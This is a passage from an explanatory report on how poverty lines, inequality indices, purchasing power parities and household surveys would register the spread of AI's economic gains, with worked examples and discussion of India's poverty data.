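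A different standard would change the size of the index but not its percentage change over time, so nobody can make progress look faster by choosing another value for z. That is a real advantage over headcounts. The weights, however, come from a value judgement that Tony Atkinson, who later led the Bank's commission on poverty, had made explicit in 1970. Atkinson asked what income, if everyone had it, would be just as good as the actual unequal distribution. The answer depends on a parameter, ε, which expresses how much one dislikes inequality:

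A = ((1/n) Σ yᵢ^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε))

If ε is 0, only the average matters, and AI raises the equivalent income in the example by 5.5 per cent, from $29.20 to $30.82. If ε is 1, the formula becomes the geometric mean and the rise is 7.2 per cent, from $12.37 to $13.27. If ε is 2, the rise is 8.9 per cent, from $5.92 to $6.45. As ε grows without limit, the rise approaches 10 per cent, because in the limit only the poorest group counts.

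The prosperity gap fixes ε at 2, so an extra dollar counts four times as much for someone with half the income. Kraay and colleagues support this value by noting that it is common in macroeconomic models and by citing an international study whose average estimate of people's aversion to inequality was 1.92. They acknowledge that such estimates vary widely.

The prosperity gap gives the poorest people so much weight that, in the example, an extra five cents a day for a person on $2 would lower it by more than a gain of any size for a person on $100. The index could therefore improve even if most people became poorer. If AI gave the poorest group its 20 cents but cost each of the other four groups 5 per cent of their income, the index would fall from 4.73 to 4.58, and none of the three headcounts would change. The index is not enough on its own for anyone worried that AI might take jobs from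 people in the middle.

Very low incomes cause a related problem. A person with a recorded income of 10 cents a day would count as much as 20 people on $2, and a recorded income of zero, which is common in surveys, would make the index impossible to calculate. Kraay and colleagues treat every income below $0.50 a day as $0.50, which is sensible, but a real gain from 30 to 40 cents would then not change the index.

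The next table compares four ways of dividing the gain. Each divides the same total, $8.10 for every five people, one from each group.

| Division of the gain | Poverty rate at $3.00 | Relative Gini | Absolute Gini | Prosperity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gain | 20% | 0.603 | $17.60 | 4.73 |
| The same percentage for everyone (5.5%) | 20% | 0.603 | $18.58 | 4.48 |
| As in the example | 20% | 0.600 | $18.48 | 4.34 |
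| The same amount for everyone ($1.62) | 0% | 0.571 | $17.60 | 3.11 |

A nowcast would also produce the row with equal percentages, because it assumes equal growth for everyone. If the five groups lived in one country and no new survey had taken place, the published prosperity gap would be 4.48 and would miss more than a third of the real improvement. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) finds that the global prosperity gap halved between 1990 and 2013 but has since narrowed by barely 1 per cent a year. Its values for 2025 and 2026 are nowcasts, so they have the same weakness.

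### Three concepts of world inequality

The example doesn't specify where the five groups live, but real data come country by country. Counting countries rather than people can change the answer as much as the choice of index. Branko Milanovic, an economist at the City University of New York, distinguishes three concepts of world inequality. The first compares countries' average incomes and counts each country once. The second weights those averages by population, as if everyone in a country had the same income. The third compares individuals by their own incomes, wherever they live.

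Suppose 12 people live in four countries: eight in a large country, one in each of two small countries, and two in a rich country. Everyone in the rich country lives on $40 a day and everyone else on $5. AI then raises incomes in the rich country to $48 and lifts two people in the large country to $25, while nobody else gains.

| Concept | Gini without AI | Gini with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Countries, each counted once | 0.477 | 0.493 |
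| Countries, weighted by population | 0.449 | 0.385 |
| Individuals | 0.449 | 0.493 |

Weighting countries by population makes AI appear to reduce inequality, because the large country's average income doubles to $10 and all eight of its people are counted as having that average. Six of them still live on $5, and inequality among individuals has risen. Inequality also rises when each country is counted once, but that is because the two small countries have fallen further behind the rich one.

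A claim about how benefits are shared among people requires the third concept, which needs data from household surveys. Statistics that compare AI use between rich and poor countries use one of the other two concepts, so they can't show who benefits within a country.

According to Lakner and Milanovic, average income in China more than tripled between 1988 and 2008, which brought the world's national averages closer together. Inequality within China rose steeply over the same period, from a Gini of 0.320 to 0.427. By one index, differences between countries' average incomes still accounted for 77 per cent of world inequality in 2008.

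### The elephant curve

The best-known growth incidence curve comes from the same study. People call it the "elephant curve" because it is high around the middle of the world distribution, drops steeply among people who are fairly well off by world standards, and rises again at the very top like a raised trunk. These are some of the figures behind it, in dollars per person per year at 2005 PPPs.

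| Position in the world distribution | 1988 | 2008 | Relative gain | Absolute gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest 10% | $201 | $251 | 25% | $50 |
| 50th to 60th percentile | $791 | $1,359 | 72% | $568 |
| 80th to 90th percentile | $7,414 | $7,754 | 5% | $340 |
| Richest 1% | $38,964 | $64,213 | 65% | $25,249 |

The elephant shape disappears when gains are measured in dollars instead of percentages. The richest 1 per cent gained more than 40 times as much as people just above the middle, and the richest 5 per cent received 44 per cent of the increase in world income. Even the 80th to 90th percentiles, whose incomes grew slowly in percentage terms, gained nearly seven times as much money as the poorest tenth.

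A growth incidence curve shows how income changed at each position in the distribution, and different people can hold the same position in different years. Many readers nevertheless took this one as a record of what had happened to particular people, with Asia's new middle class as the winners of globalisation and the lower middle class of rich countries as the losers. Suppose that in the five-group world AI had instead raised the $5 group's income to $12 and left the other incomes unchanged. The second-lowest income would rise from $5 to $10 and the middle one from $10 to $12. A growth incidence curve would show a 20 per cent gain in the middle, although the people who started there gained nothing and were overtaken by the group that started on $5.

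Such overtaking happened on a huge scale between 1988 and 2008. People in China made up almost 40 per cent of the poorest 5 per cent of humanity in 1988 and none of it in 2008. The richest tenth of urban Chinese rose from the 68th percentile of world income to the 83rd. Around the 83rd percentile, the curve partly compares Chinese incomes in 2008 with Latin American incomes in 1988, so it shows slow growth even though Chinese incomes rose quickly.

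To deal with this, Lakner and Milanovic drew a second curve that followed each tenth of each country's population from its starting position. This removes the effect of one country overtaking another, though it still doesn't follow individuals, who move between tenths and are born and die. The second curve had the same shape as the first. Growth was fastest around the 40th percentile of 1988, where 90 per cent of people were Asian, and slowest around the 85th. Of the 420 million people between the 81st and 90th percentiles, about 365 million lived in rich economies, mostly in the lower half of their own country's distribution. In the United States and Germany, incomes grew by less than 20 per cent in 20 years for almost the entire lower half. Growth at the very top was weaker on the second curve, because some of those who started in the richest 1 per cent had dropped out of it.

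In 2016, Adam Corlett of the Resolution Foundation, a British think tank, argued that much of the slow growth reflected Japan's long stagnation, the collapse of incomes in formerly communist countries and changes in the mix of countries and populations. He therefore saw the curve as weak evidence that globalisation had squeezed the Western lower middle class in general. Lakner and Milanovic's data are evidence against only a small part of this argument. Without the formerly communist countries, people from rich economies still made up 78 per cent of the slow-growing group, but that doesn't show why their incomes stagnated.

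The data for 1988 were also sparse. Surveys covered less than 30 per cent of the population of sub-Saharan Africa that year, and the second curve includes only four countries from the region. A rough correction for top incomes that surveys miss removed almost all of the fall in the global Gini.

The pattern did not last. In *After the Financial Crisis*, Milanovic (2021) found that between 2008 and 2013 income growth among the richest 1 per cent slowed sharply and the global Gini fell by 4.8 points on a 100-point scale. Growth in China and India explained about two thirds of that fall.

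### The poorest since 1990

Average consumption worldwide has risen about 70 per cent since 1990, while the average among the extreme poor, those below the $3.00-a-day line, has risen only 10 per cent. This comparison does not follow a fixed set of people either. In dollars, according to the World Bank, the world average rose from $13 to $22 a day and the average among the extreme poor from $1.80 to $1.95, so the gap nearly doubled, from about $11 to $20. Over the past decade, the average among the extreme poor has declined.

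Part of this contrast is built into the measure. Nobody who lives on more than $3.00 counts as extremely poor, so the group's average can never exceed $3.00. Starting from $1.80, it could have risen by at most 67 per cent, too little to keep pace with the world average, however well the people who were poor in 1990 went on to do.

The group's membership also changed. In 1990, around a billion people in China lived in extreme poverty, and by 2015 almost none did, according to the World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon*. India's rapid progress began about a decade after China's. As people in both countries left the group, a growing share of those who remained lived in sub-Saharan Africa.

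Average consumption among the poor can fall when people leave poverty, because they are no longer counted in the average. Suppose that eight poor people in one country live on $1.90 a day and two in another live on $1.40, an average of $1.80. The first eight double their incomes and leave poverty, while the other two gain 25 per cent and reach $1.75. The average among the poor has fallen to $1.75, although all ten people are better off. We can therefore learn little from the Bank's figure of 10 per cent about how people who were poor in 1990 have fared since.

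Even so, the poorest are not necessarily doing well. The World Bank found that the average income of the poorest tenth of humanity grew by only 0.1 per cent a year over the last decade. This average can rise past any poverty line, but the group's membership changes, and fast population growth in poor countries can lower the average even if nobody's income falls. Still, the slowdown is large. In Lakner and Milanovic's data, the average income of the poorest tenth grew by about 1.1 per cent a year between 1988 and 2008.

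Regional growth incidence curves support the same conclusion. From 2000 to 2019, poorer households in sub-Saharan Africa gained more in percentage terms than richer ones, though growth there was modest. From 2019 to 2025, growth among the region's poorest was close to zero. Poorer households in South Asia continued to do relatively well, while consumption fell among the poorest in the Bank's region covering the Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan.

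Most of this stagnation came before AI tools were in wide use, but it is a baseline for judging their effect. A fairly small benefit from AI would be large by recent standards. At 0.1 per cent a year, the poorest tenth would need about 95 years to gain the 10 per cent that AI gives the poorest group in the example.

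## Converting incomes and AI prices between countries

The poverty lines, indices and curves described so far all use incomes in international dollars. Statisticians convert these incomes from local currencies, and a different conversion would move whole countries up or down the world distribution without any change in how people live. The conversion matters even more for AI, because a chatbot subscription or a phone costs about the same in dollars almost everywhere, while the price of a haircut or a bus ride varies between countries.

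### How statisticians construct PPPs

PPPs come from the International Comparison Program (ICP), a partnership of statistical agencies that the World Bank coordinates. The program started in 1968, and its tenth round, the 2021 round, covered 176 economies, according to the World Bank's *Global purchasing power parities data released for 2021* (2024).

Deaton and Heston (2010), two economists who advised on the 2005 round, explain the procedure in *Understanding PPPs and PPP-based National Accounts*. Price collectors in each country look for the items on a detailed list. One entry on the African list was a 100-gram tin or jar of Nescafé Classic, made only from Robusta beans. Statisticians then group similar items, such as several kinds of rice, under 128 headings and average the prices within each. They usually count every kind of rice equally because they have no data on how much people spend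 on each. Finally, they combine the headings into a single PPP, weighting each by its share of spending in the national accounts.

The result depends on whose spending provides the weights. In the invented country from the earlier examples, a dollar buys 500 units of local currency at the market exchange rate. Suppose that people there and in the United States buy only two things.

| | Price in the United States | Price in the invented country | Units per dollar |
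|---|---|---|---|
| Cooked meal | $10 | 1,000 units | 100 |
| Shirt | $20 | 10,000 units | 500 |

Americans buy one shirt for every two meals. That basket costs $40 in the United States and 12,000 units in the invented country, which gives a rate of 300 units to the dollar. People in the invented country buy one shirt for every 22 meals. Their basket costs 32,000 units at home and would cost $240 in the United States, which gives 133 units to the dollar. Someone who spends 32,000 units a month therefore lives on $107 by the American basket and $240 by her own. (At the market exchange rate, it would be $64.)

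The gap arises because people buy more of whatever is cheap where they live. Meals are cheap in the invented country, so people eat a lot of them, and valuing all those meals at American prices makes their consumption look large. Neither basket is more correct than the other. Statisticians usually compromise by taking the geometric mean of the two rates, known as the Fisher index:

F = √(300 × 133.3) = 200

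This is the PPP of 200 units used for the invented country throughout. Deaton and Heston calculated from the 2005 prices that the rate based on American spending was 1.06 times the rate based on local spending for Canada, 1.6 times for India, 1.8 times for Nigeria and 9.6 times for Tajikistan. They doubt that some comparisons with spreads as wide as Tajikistan's mean anything.

With more than two countries, the Fisher rates don't quite fit together. Converting dollars to rupees directly gives a slightly different answer from converting them to pesos first. Most regions in the ICP solve this by averaging over every possible route:

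PPP of country c = (∏ⱼ F₁ⱼ × Fⱼ꜀)^(1/M)

Here country 1 is the United States, M is the number of countries, and F₁ⱼ × Fⱼ꜀ is the rate found by converting from country 1 to country c through country j. The drawback of this solution is that the rate between the rupee and the dollar depends partly on prices in other countries, such as Peru.

Other formulas are just as defensible and give different estimates of inequality between countries. From the same 2005 prices, Deaton and Heston calculated the Gini coefficient of countries' GDP per head, weighted by population. It ranged from 0.527 to 0.542 under three formulas, and was 0.580 under the official PPPs. The gap between the lowest and highest estimates, about five points, is as large as the fall in the global Gini that Milanovic found between 2008 and 2013.

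### Why services are cheap in poor countries

A haircut takes about as long in Delhi as in Denver, but a barber in Delhi charges far less because the other jobs open to him pay far less. The gap persists because few Americans will fly to Delhi for a haircut and the barber can't freely move to Denver. Shirts are easy to ship, so trade keeps their prices closer together.

Cheap services make a poor country's income much higher at PPP than at market exchange rates. India's GDP per head in 2005 was $797 at the market rate and $2,222 at PPP, so its price level, the PPP exchange rate divided by the market rate, was 0.36. Most of this difference is a real benefit to Indians, because they pay less for services such as haircuts.

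A cheaper service may not be equivalent to a more expensive one. At market exchange rates, government health workers in Hong Kong earned 120 times as much as those in Laos. Earlier rounds of the International Comparison Program (ICP) assumed that workers in the same occupation were equally productive everywhere, which implied that people in Laos received far more government services than their richer neighbours. In 2005, the ICP corrected for this in Asia, Africa and Western Asia by allowing for how much capital each country's workers had. The correction cut the estimate of China's government services per head from 55 to 24 per cent of Hong Kong's. The ICP made no such correction in Europe or South America, so comparisons between regions became less consistent. The World Bank's poverty counts avoid this problem because they use a purchasing power parity (PPP) for household consumption alone.

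Some goods sold in one country have no counterpart in another. Deaton and Heston give the example of a farm labourer in Thailand who lives on rice and one in Ethiopia who lives on teff, a local grain. Rice is hard to find in Ethiopia, and nobody sells teff in Thailand, so the prices of their diets can't be compared directly. The ICP can compare them through a third country that sells both grains, but the result then depends entirely on prices that neither labourer pays.

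Insisting on identical products creates a different distortion. To connect the world's regions in 2005, the ICP had 18 countries price a common list of more than 1,000 items. Price collectors in Cameroon found Bordeaux supérieur, peeled frozen shrimp and a front-loading washing machine with electronic programme selection. Based only on prices from this list, Cameroon appeared more expensive than Hong Kong. Deaton and Heston remark that this may be true for a Hong Kong businessman posted to Cameroon, but it is a poor measure of the cost of living for most Cameroonians.

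### How new prices moved the world's poor

The 2005 round made Asia look much poorer. China's estimated GDP per head for that year fell from $6,757 to $4,088, and India's from $3,452 to $2,222. China had never taken part in a full round before, and its statisticians collected prices in only 11 cities and their surroundings. Deaton and Heston thought these prices were about 20 per cent above the national average and correcting them would raise Chinese GDP by about 10 per cent.

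When the World Bank adopted the new PPPs, almost half a billion more people counted as poor, and measured inequality between rich and poor countries rose. Deaton (2010), in *Price Indexes, Inequality, and the Measurement of World Poverty*, argued that the increase in poverty came mainly from the way the Bank had updated its poverty line, rather than from the new prices. The Bank had recalculated the line from a new group of countries that left out India, whose national poverty line was very low for its income.

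The 2011 round reversed much of the increase in inequality. Deaton and Aten (2014), in *Trying to Understand the PPPs in ICP2011*, traced the reversal to how the ICP had linked its regions in 2005. Using two methods, they estimated that the 2005 PPPs for household consumption in Africa, Western Asia and Asia outside Japan had been 18 to 26 per cent too high relative to the United States. A family living on $3.00 a day would have appeared to live on about $2.40 to $2.54. If the poverty line had stayed the same, the correction would have removed hundreds of millions of people from the poverty count. But the World Bank raised its line from $1.25 to $1.90 when it adopted the 2011 prices, which cancelled most of the effect.

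The 2021 prices moved estimates in the same direction, but by less. Our World in Data calculated that the income separating the world's poorest tenth from everyone else in 2024 was 16 per cent higher in real terms after the June 2025 revision, because of the new prices and new household surveys together. The World Bank published estimated PPPs for 19 economies that did not take part in the 2021 round, according to its report to the United Nations (2025).

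All PPPs now used for poverty counts are based on prices collected before ChatGPT existed. The next round uses prices from 2024, and the World Bank plans to publish it in 2027, together with revised PPPs for 2021 and estimates for the years between. The ICP expected more countries to take part, including Eritrea, Libya and Venezuela, but a shortage of money threatened the whole program, according to slides from the World Bank's *ICP Inter-Agency Coordination Group Meeting* (2025). Work has continued since, and in June 2026 statisticians from former Soviet countries met in Bishkek to discuss their region's preliminary results (CIS-STAT, *Meeting of specialists from national statistical offices of the CIS countries*, 2026). The ICP is also considering annual PPPs, and the World Bank's *Annual PPP Production Task Force* makes the case for them. More frequent PPPs would help with AI because its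 prices change much too fast for a round every three or four years to track.

### Whether PPPs suit the poor

The Global Policy Forum's summary of Pogge and Reddy's objection lists limousine rides, luxury hotels and pedicures as things that PPPs cover but the poor rarely buy. Services like these are very cheap in poor countries. Food is cheaper there too, but usually by less, so a conversion based on all goods and services overstates how much food a poor household can buy. The error could also grow over time, because if richer people in a poor country bought more cheap services, the PPP could change in a way that made the poor look better off.

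In 2005, the PPP for household consumption as a whole was 32.7 Kenyan shillings to the dollar, but for rice it was 44.6. A Kenyan with three international dollars a day had 98 shillings, which bought only as much rice as $2.20 would have in the United States. In Vietnam, however, rice was cheap even compared with other things. Three international dollars there bought as much rice as $4.13 would have in the United States, so the general PPP understated what a household that lived on rice could buy.

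Martin Ravallion, the World Bank economist behind the original dollar-a-day line, replied that getting a different number from another method is no criticism of the Bank's method. He also argued that the level of the line matters little once people understand how the Bank sets it. Pogge and Reddy accepted the first point, since a table that measures 50 inches also measures 127 centimetres. But they objected that the Bank's measure does not track what poor people can afford, whatever the units. Ravallion did not address this objection in his reply, and he wrote in a later paper for the Center for Global Development that the price comparisons still had unresolved problems.

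The best evidence on the dispute comes from Deaton and Dupriez (2011), in *Purchasing Power Parity Exchange Rates for the Global Poor*. They used household surveys from 62 developing countries to see what people near the poverty line buy, then recalculated the PPPs using that spending as weights. Because they needed the PPPs to identify who was near the line, and those people's spending to calculate the PPPs, they repeated the two steps until the results agreed.

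The new PPPs differed little from the ordinary ones. In all 62 countries, the poor spend a larger share of their budgets on food than the average person does, so the reweighting affects every country in a similar way and barely changes the rates between them.

Deaton and Dupriez still counted only 865 to 874 million poor people in 2005, compared with the World Bank's 1.32 billion. Most of the difference came from using the national poverty lines of 50 countries, including India, instead of 15. Correcting the price of housing accounted for more than 100 million. In Ghana, for example, the national accounts recorded hardly any spending on rent, so the ICP's calculations made housing there look about 20 times cheaper than other things.

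This result weakens Pogge and Reddy's objection for comparisons among poor countries, though Deaton and Dupriez changed only the weights. They had no separate data on the prices poor people pay, which may be higher if a family can only afford to buy rice by the cup. The objection is stronger for comparisons between poor and rich countries. Deaton and Dupriez's poverty line was almost the same in Indian rupees under all three of their formulas, but in dollars it ranged from $0.92 to $1.19. They concluded that American prices should play no part in setting the line. But comparing an Indian farmer's gains from AI with an American programmer's requires American prices.

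### What an AI subscription costs a poor household

An AI subscription is easy to compare across countries because it is nearly the same product everywhere. But it is not typical of what poor people buy, and its price has little to do with local wages. The same is true of phones and data-centre chips, which manufacturers sell on a world market.

ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month, according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus*. Leaving aside inflation since 2021, someone at the $3.00 poverty line in a country with a price level of 0.35 lives on $1.05 a day at the market exchange rate, or $32 a month. OpenAI charges market dollars, so the subscription would take 63 per cent of her budget. Comparing the $20 with her monthly budget of 91 international dollars would give only 22 per cent. The same mistake would put the cost of a $100 phone at 33 days' budget instead of 95.

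Companies can charge less in poorer countries, and OpenAI partly does so in India. Beebom's *OpenAI ChatGPT Go plan launched in India* lists the rupee prices from August 2025, when OpenAI introduced Go, a cheaper plan with lower limits than Plus. India's PPP for household consumption was a little over 20 rupees to the dollar in 2021, and prices there had risen by roughly a fifth by 2025. The $3.00 line was therefore worth about 75 rupees a day, or 2,280 a month. The plans cost approximately the following shares of that monthly amount.

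| Plan | Price per month | Share of one person's budget at the line | Share of a family of five's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 399 rupees | 17% | 3.5% |
| Plus | 1,999 rupees | 88% | 18% |
| Pro | 19,900 rupees | 870% | 174% |

Plus takes an even larger share in India than in the hypothetical country because India's price level is now below 0.35. OpenAI offers no real discount on Plus there. The rupee price includes sales tax, according to Croma's *OpenAI brings ChatGPT local pricing to India with subscription plans in rupees*, and comes to about $19 without it. Go is much cheaper, but it is a different product, so its price doesn't show that Indians pay less for the same thing. Go would still take 3.5 per cent of the budget of a family at the line, which is a lot to spend on something other than food.

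In November 2025, OpenAI began offering new Indian users a free year of ChatGPT Go, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users* (2025). The first free years ended in November 2026. A count of people on paid plans during the offer would have included many who paid nothing, so it would have been a poor measure of what they could afford.

### How price indices treat AI

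Many people use only free AI services, which barely show up in price statistics. Statisticians weight each price by what households spend on the product, so a free product has a weight of zero.

This can make someone who gains from AI look poorer. Suppose a woman in the invented country lives on 600 units a day, exactly $3.00, and spends 30 of them on a tutor for her son. She replaces the tutor with a free chatbot that teaches him just as well. If she spends the 30 units on food instead, a survey still records $3.00, although her family now has the lessons and more food. If she instead works less and earns 30 units less, the survey records $2.85, and the World Bank counts her as extremely poor, even though her family has everything it had before and she has more free time. Economists can estimate the value of free services separately, as consumer surplus, but household surveys and PPPs leave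 it out.

Falling prices are hard to measure even when people do pay. To measure inflation, statisticians follow the price of the same product from month to month. Suppose an AI company charges $10 for a given amount of work by its model, then replaces the model with an equally good one and charges $2. If statisticians treat the new model as a different product and just start following its price, the price index shows no fall, because neither model's price changed while it was on sale. Yet customers now pay 80 per cent less for the same work. If statisticians treat the two models as the same product, they record this fall correctly, but they would miss any improvement when a better model replaces an old one at the same price.

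Statisticians can adjust AI prices for quality by estimating how much buyers pay for features such as speed and memory, as they have long done for computers. The useful qualities of a chatbot are harder to list. The adjustment would also mainly affect the figures for people who pay for AI. If a subscription makes up 1 per cent of a household's spending and its quality doubles at the same price, the household's measured cost of living falls by about half a per cent. The figure doesn't change for a household that pays nothing for AI, even if the free version has improved just as much.

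New services have no earlier price for comparison. For example, nobody could buy a general-purpose AI tutor in 2019 at any price. In theory, economists can imagine a price so high that nobody would have bought the product, and treat its arrival as a fall from that price. But the imagined price is hard to estimate, and statistical offices generally skip this step. They start tracking a new product once enough people buy it, so they miss the gain from its becoming available.

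Comparisons between countries are also difficult because the same service can be better in one country than in another. A chatbot may answer well in English and badly in Amharic, but the ICP would treat identical subscriptions as the same product. Deaton and Heston similarly doubt that brain surgery in Nairobi is the same as brain surgery in Geneva. According to the World Bank, the ICP's technical advisers were still researching quality differences in services in 2025.

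AI could also change a country's PPP without changing anything in that country. If it halved the price of the American meal in the earlier example to $5, and people kept buying the same baskets, the PPP would rise from 200 to 314 units to the dollar. The invented family that lived on $2.71 a day would then appear to live on $1.73. Part of this fall is only a change of unit, because a dollar would buy more in the United States than before. The World Bank would also convert national poverty lines at the new PPP, so its international poverty line would fall too. But anyone who compared the family's old and new figures would wrongly conclude that AI had made it poorer.

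### Which conversion to use

Honohan (2020), in *Using Purchasing Power Parities to Compare Countries*, calls PPPs invaluable for comparing countries but urges caution in using them. The right conversion for a claim about AI depends on the question, and some questions don't require any conversion.

| Question | Conversion |
|---|---|
| How well does a household live compared with one in another country? | PPP for household consumption |
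| Has a household's living standard risen over time? | None: local currency, adjusted for local inflation |
| Can a household afford a phone or an AI subscription? | None: the local price as a share of its budget in local currency |
| Can a government or a local firm afford chips or foreign AI services? | Market exchange rate |
| How much does a foreign AI company earn in a country? | Market exchange rate |

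The gap between PPP and market exchange rates is large enough to change who seems to benefit. Suppose AI raises an Indian tailor's income by 25 rupees a day and an American's by $2.00. At PPP, the tailor gains about $1.00, half as much as the American. At the market rate of roughly 88 rupees to the dollar in 2025, she gains 28 cents, about a seventh as much. The PPP figure better reflects how much her life improves if she spends the money on food, rent and bus fares, while the market figure is closer if she spends it on a phone.

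Mixing the two conversions in one calculation gives a meaningless total. When an Indian household pays 399 rupees for ChatGPT Go, OpenAI and the tax authorities receive about $4.50 between them, but the household gives up about $16 worth of consumption at PPP. If a study calculated each side's share by adding household gains in international dollars to company revenue in market dollars, the household gains would count for about three and a half times as much as they would at market rates.

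## Household surveys and the people they miss

In many poor countries, the latest household survey is several years old, and even a recent one leaves some people out. The World Bank's estimates of poverty today therefore depend partly on how it fills these gaps.

### Bringing an old survey up to date

To move a survey to a later year, the Bank multiplies every household's living standard by the same factor:

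y₁ = y₀ × (1 + s × g)

Here y₀ is the living standard that the survey recorded, and g is growth per person since then in the national accounts, after inflation. The Bank assumes that a share of this growth, s, reaches households. *March 2024 Update to the Poverty and Inequality Platform (PIP)* (Castaneda Aguilar, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) sets the share at 0.7 for countries whose surveys record consumption and at 1 for those whose surveys record income. The Bank measures growth by GDP in low- and lower-middle-income countries and by household consumption in richer ones. Its log of later updates lists no change to these rules.

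The share is below 1 for consumption because surveys have tended to show slower growth than the national accounts. Mahler and Newhouse (2024), in *Changes to the Extrapolation Method for Global Poverty Estimation*, tested several rules on past data and found that this one reduced the average error by 7.5 per cent. They estimated that this was 60 per cent of the improvement possible with the available information, so even the best rule would have left about seven eighths of the error.

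At a share of 0.7, growth of 12 per cent raises the invented family of five from $2.71 a day to only $2.94, instead of $3.04, so the Bank still counts it as extremely poor. The economy would have to grow by more than 15 per cent per person for the Bank to count the family as above the line.

Estimates for the current year use the same method, according to Aron, Castaneda Aguilar and colleagues (2024), in *September 2024 Update to the Poverty and Inequality Platform (PIP)*, so they too leave inequality within each country as it was in the last survey. Suppose that AI raises GDP per person by 6 per cent in a low-income country of 50 million people, and that the owners of a few firms receive all of the gain. For a woman who lives on $2.90 a day, the calculation is:

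- Growth assumed to reach her: 0.7 × 6% = 4.2%
- Her estimated living standard: $2.90 × 1.042 = $3.02

A woman who still lives on $2.90 a day may be wrongly counted as having left extreme poverty. If the same error affects everyone living on between $2.88 and $3.00, and they make up 2 per cent of a population of 50 million, the poverty count falls by a million.

The World Bank's poverty nowcasts for 2025 and 2026 use growth projections published in June 2026, so they may include growth that hasn't happened yet. If forecasters expected AI to speed up growth in a poor country, the country's estimated poverty rate would fall straight away.

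The share of 0.7 could also be wrong for growth that comes from AI. It reflects how household consumption followed growth in the past, when wages made up much of national income. If AI shifted income from wages to profits, less of the growth would reach ordinary households, and researchers would not know how much less until they had new surveys.

The Bank publishes a second set of nowcasts for people interested in a single country. Its country specialists choose the methods they think suit each country, so these nowcasts could account for uneven gains from AI. But the methods differ between countries and change over time, and the Bank uses the uniform method for its regional and global totals.

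### How much data the Bank requires

The Bank publishes regional and global estimates only when surveys cover enough people. It considers a country covered in a given year if there is a survey from within three years of that year. A regional estimate requires coverage of at least half of the region's population. A global estimate requires coverage of half of the world's people and half of those in low- and lower-middle-income countries.

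This rule counts everyone equally, whether or not they are likely to be poor. The World Bank's June 2025 figures for 2022 covered 82.5 per cent of the world's population but only 48.8 per cent of sub-Saharan Africa's, largely because Nigeria had no recent survey (World Bank, 2025). The global figure passed the test even though the figure for sub-Saharan Africa failed it, and about two thirds of the extremely poor people in the global figure lived in that region.

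Coverage has since improved. According to the September 2026 update, every region meets the coverage threshold for 2022 to 2024, and a 2024 survey from Uganda brought Eastern and Southern Africa over the threshold for 2024. But a country can count as covered even if its survey contains no information about AI. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger all have surveys for 2021, which count towards coverage until 2024 even though they predate ChatGPT's release.

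During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Bank applied a stricter rule. It counted a country as covered only if there was a survey from the same year, because it didn't want to describe the pandemic with pre-pandemic data. As a result, until March 2024 it published no global estimate for any year after 2019. It still doesn't count surveys from before 2020 towards coverage for later years. If AI disrupted jobs as suddenly and unevenly as the pandemic did, the same reasoning would rule out extrapolating from surveys taken before AI tools spread.

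Very old surveys can produce large errors. Until 2024, the World Bank's latest survey from Uzbekistan dated from 2003, so its estimate of poverty there in 2019 relied on sixteen years of assumed growth. When the Bank added a survey from 2022, its estimate of the number of extremely poor people in Europe and Central Asia in 2019 fell from 11 million to 2 million.

### India's decade without a survey

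Even a large country can go a long time without usable data, as India did. Its statistical office ran a consumption survey in 2011–12 and another in 2017–18, but the government withheld the second, citing problems with its quality. Leaked tables from it suggested that poverty had risen slightly. The next survey took place in 2022–23.

In the meantime, the World Bank at first extrapolated from the 2011–12 survey. For the first three years, the shares of growth it assumed were 70 per cent in rural areas and 55 per cent in urban ones, according to an older edition of its methodology handbook. Later, it used estimates from a private company's household survey. Brookings' *India eliminates extreme poverty* criticises that survey and contrasts the Bank's poverty rate of 10 per cent for 2020, at the old line of $1.90, with a rate of 2 per cent in the 2022–23 data.

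The new survey did not settle the matter, because the statistical office had changed how it asked about spending. Most earlier surveys asked what a household had consumed in the past 30 days. The new one asks about the past seven days for foods such as vegetables and milk, and about the past year for items such as clothing and schooling. People remember last week's purchases better than last month's, so households report more consumption in the new survey.

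In 2011–12, the statistical office tried both sets of questions on separate samples, so the effect of this change alone is known. Under the old $2.15 poverty line, the new questions lowered India's extreme poverty rate for that year from 22.9 to 16.2 per cent, according to the government's Press Information Bureau. That is a difference of more than 80 million people.

The World Bank uses the new questions for both years, which deals with that problem. But the statistical office changed several other things at the same time. In The India Forum's *The Great Indian Poverty Debate* (2025), the economist Gaurav Datt lists them:

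- The questionnaire grew from 347 items to 405, and longer lists usually prompt people to report more.
- Interviewers now visit each household three times instead of once, which also tends to raise reported consumption.
- They enter answers on a computer instead of on paper, which may lower it.
- The new way of choosing households may pick more wealthy ones, especially in cities.

The statistical office did not run a bridge survey, which would have measured the combined effect by using the old method on one sample and the new method on another. According to the World Bank's *India* (2025), the methodology note behind its estimates, without such a survey nobody can say for certain how far the changes distort the comparison, but the new sampling method is likely to make consumption look higher and inequality lower.

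Estimates of India's poverty rate in 2022–23 range from 2.4 to 26.4 per cent, partly because they use different poverty lines. The changes since 2011–12 are therefore more informative.

| Estimate | Poverty line | 2011–12 | 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank | $3.00 a day | 27.1% | 5.3% |
| Brookings | $1.90 a day | 12.2% | 2% |
| Himanshu and colleagues, comparing the surveys directly | Indian national line | 22% | 10% |
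| Himanshu and colleagues, predicting from consumption surveys | Indian national line | 22% | 10–13% |
| Himanshu and colleagues, predicting from employment surveys | Indian national line | 22% | 16–18% |

*Has Poverty Decline in India Faltered Since 2011/12?* (Himanshu, Lanjouw and Schirmer, 2025), the source of the last two rows, avoids comparing the two consumption figures. It estimates how consumption in 2011–12 varied with household characteristics that both surveys record in the same way, then uses this relationship to predict what each household in the later survey would have reported under the old method. For the employment surveys, these characteristics can include wages and types of work, which respond to the economy faster than most of those in the consumption surveys.

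With the same poverty line, poverty estimates from the direct comparison and the employment surveys differ by six to eight percentage points, or around 100 million people. Himanshu and colleagues give little weight to their own direct comparison because it doesn't correct for the changes in the survey.

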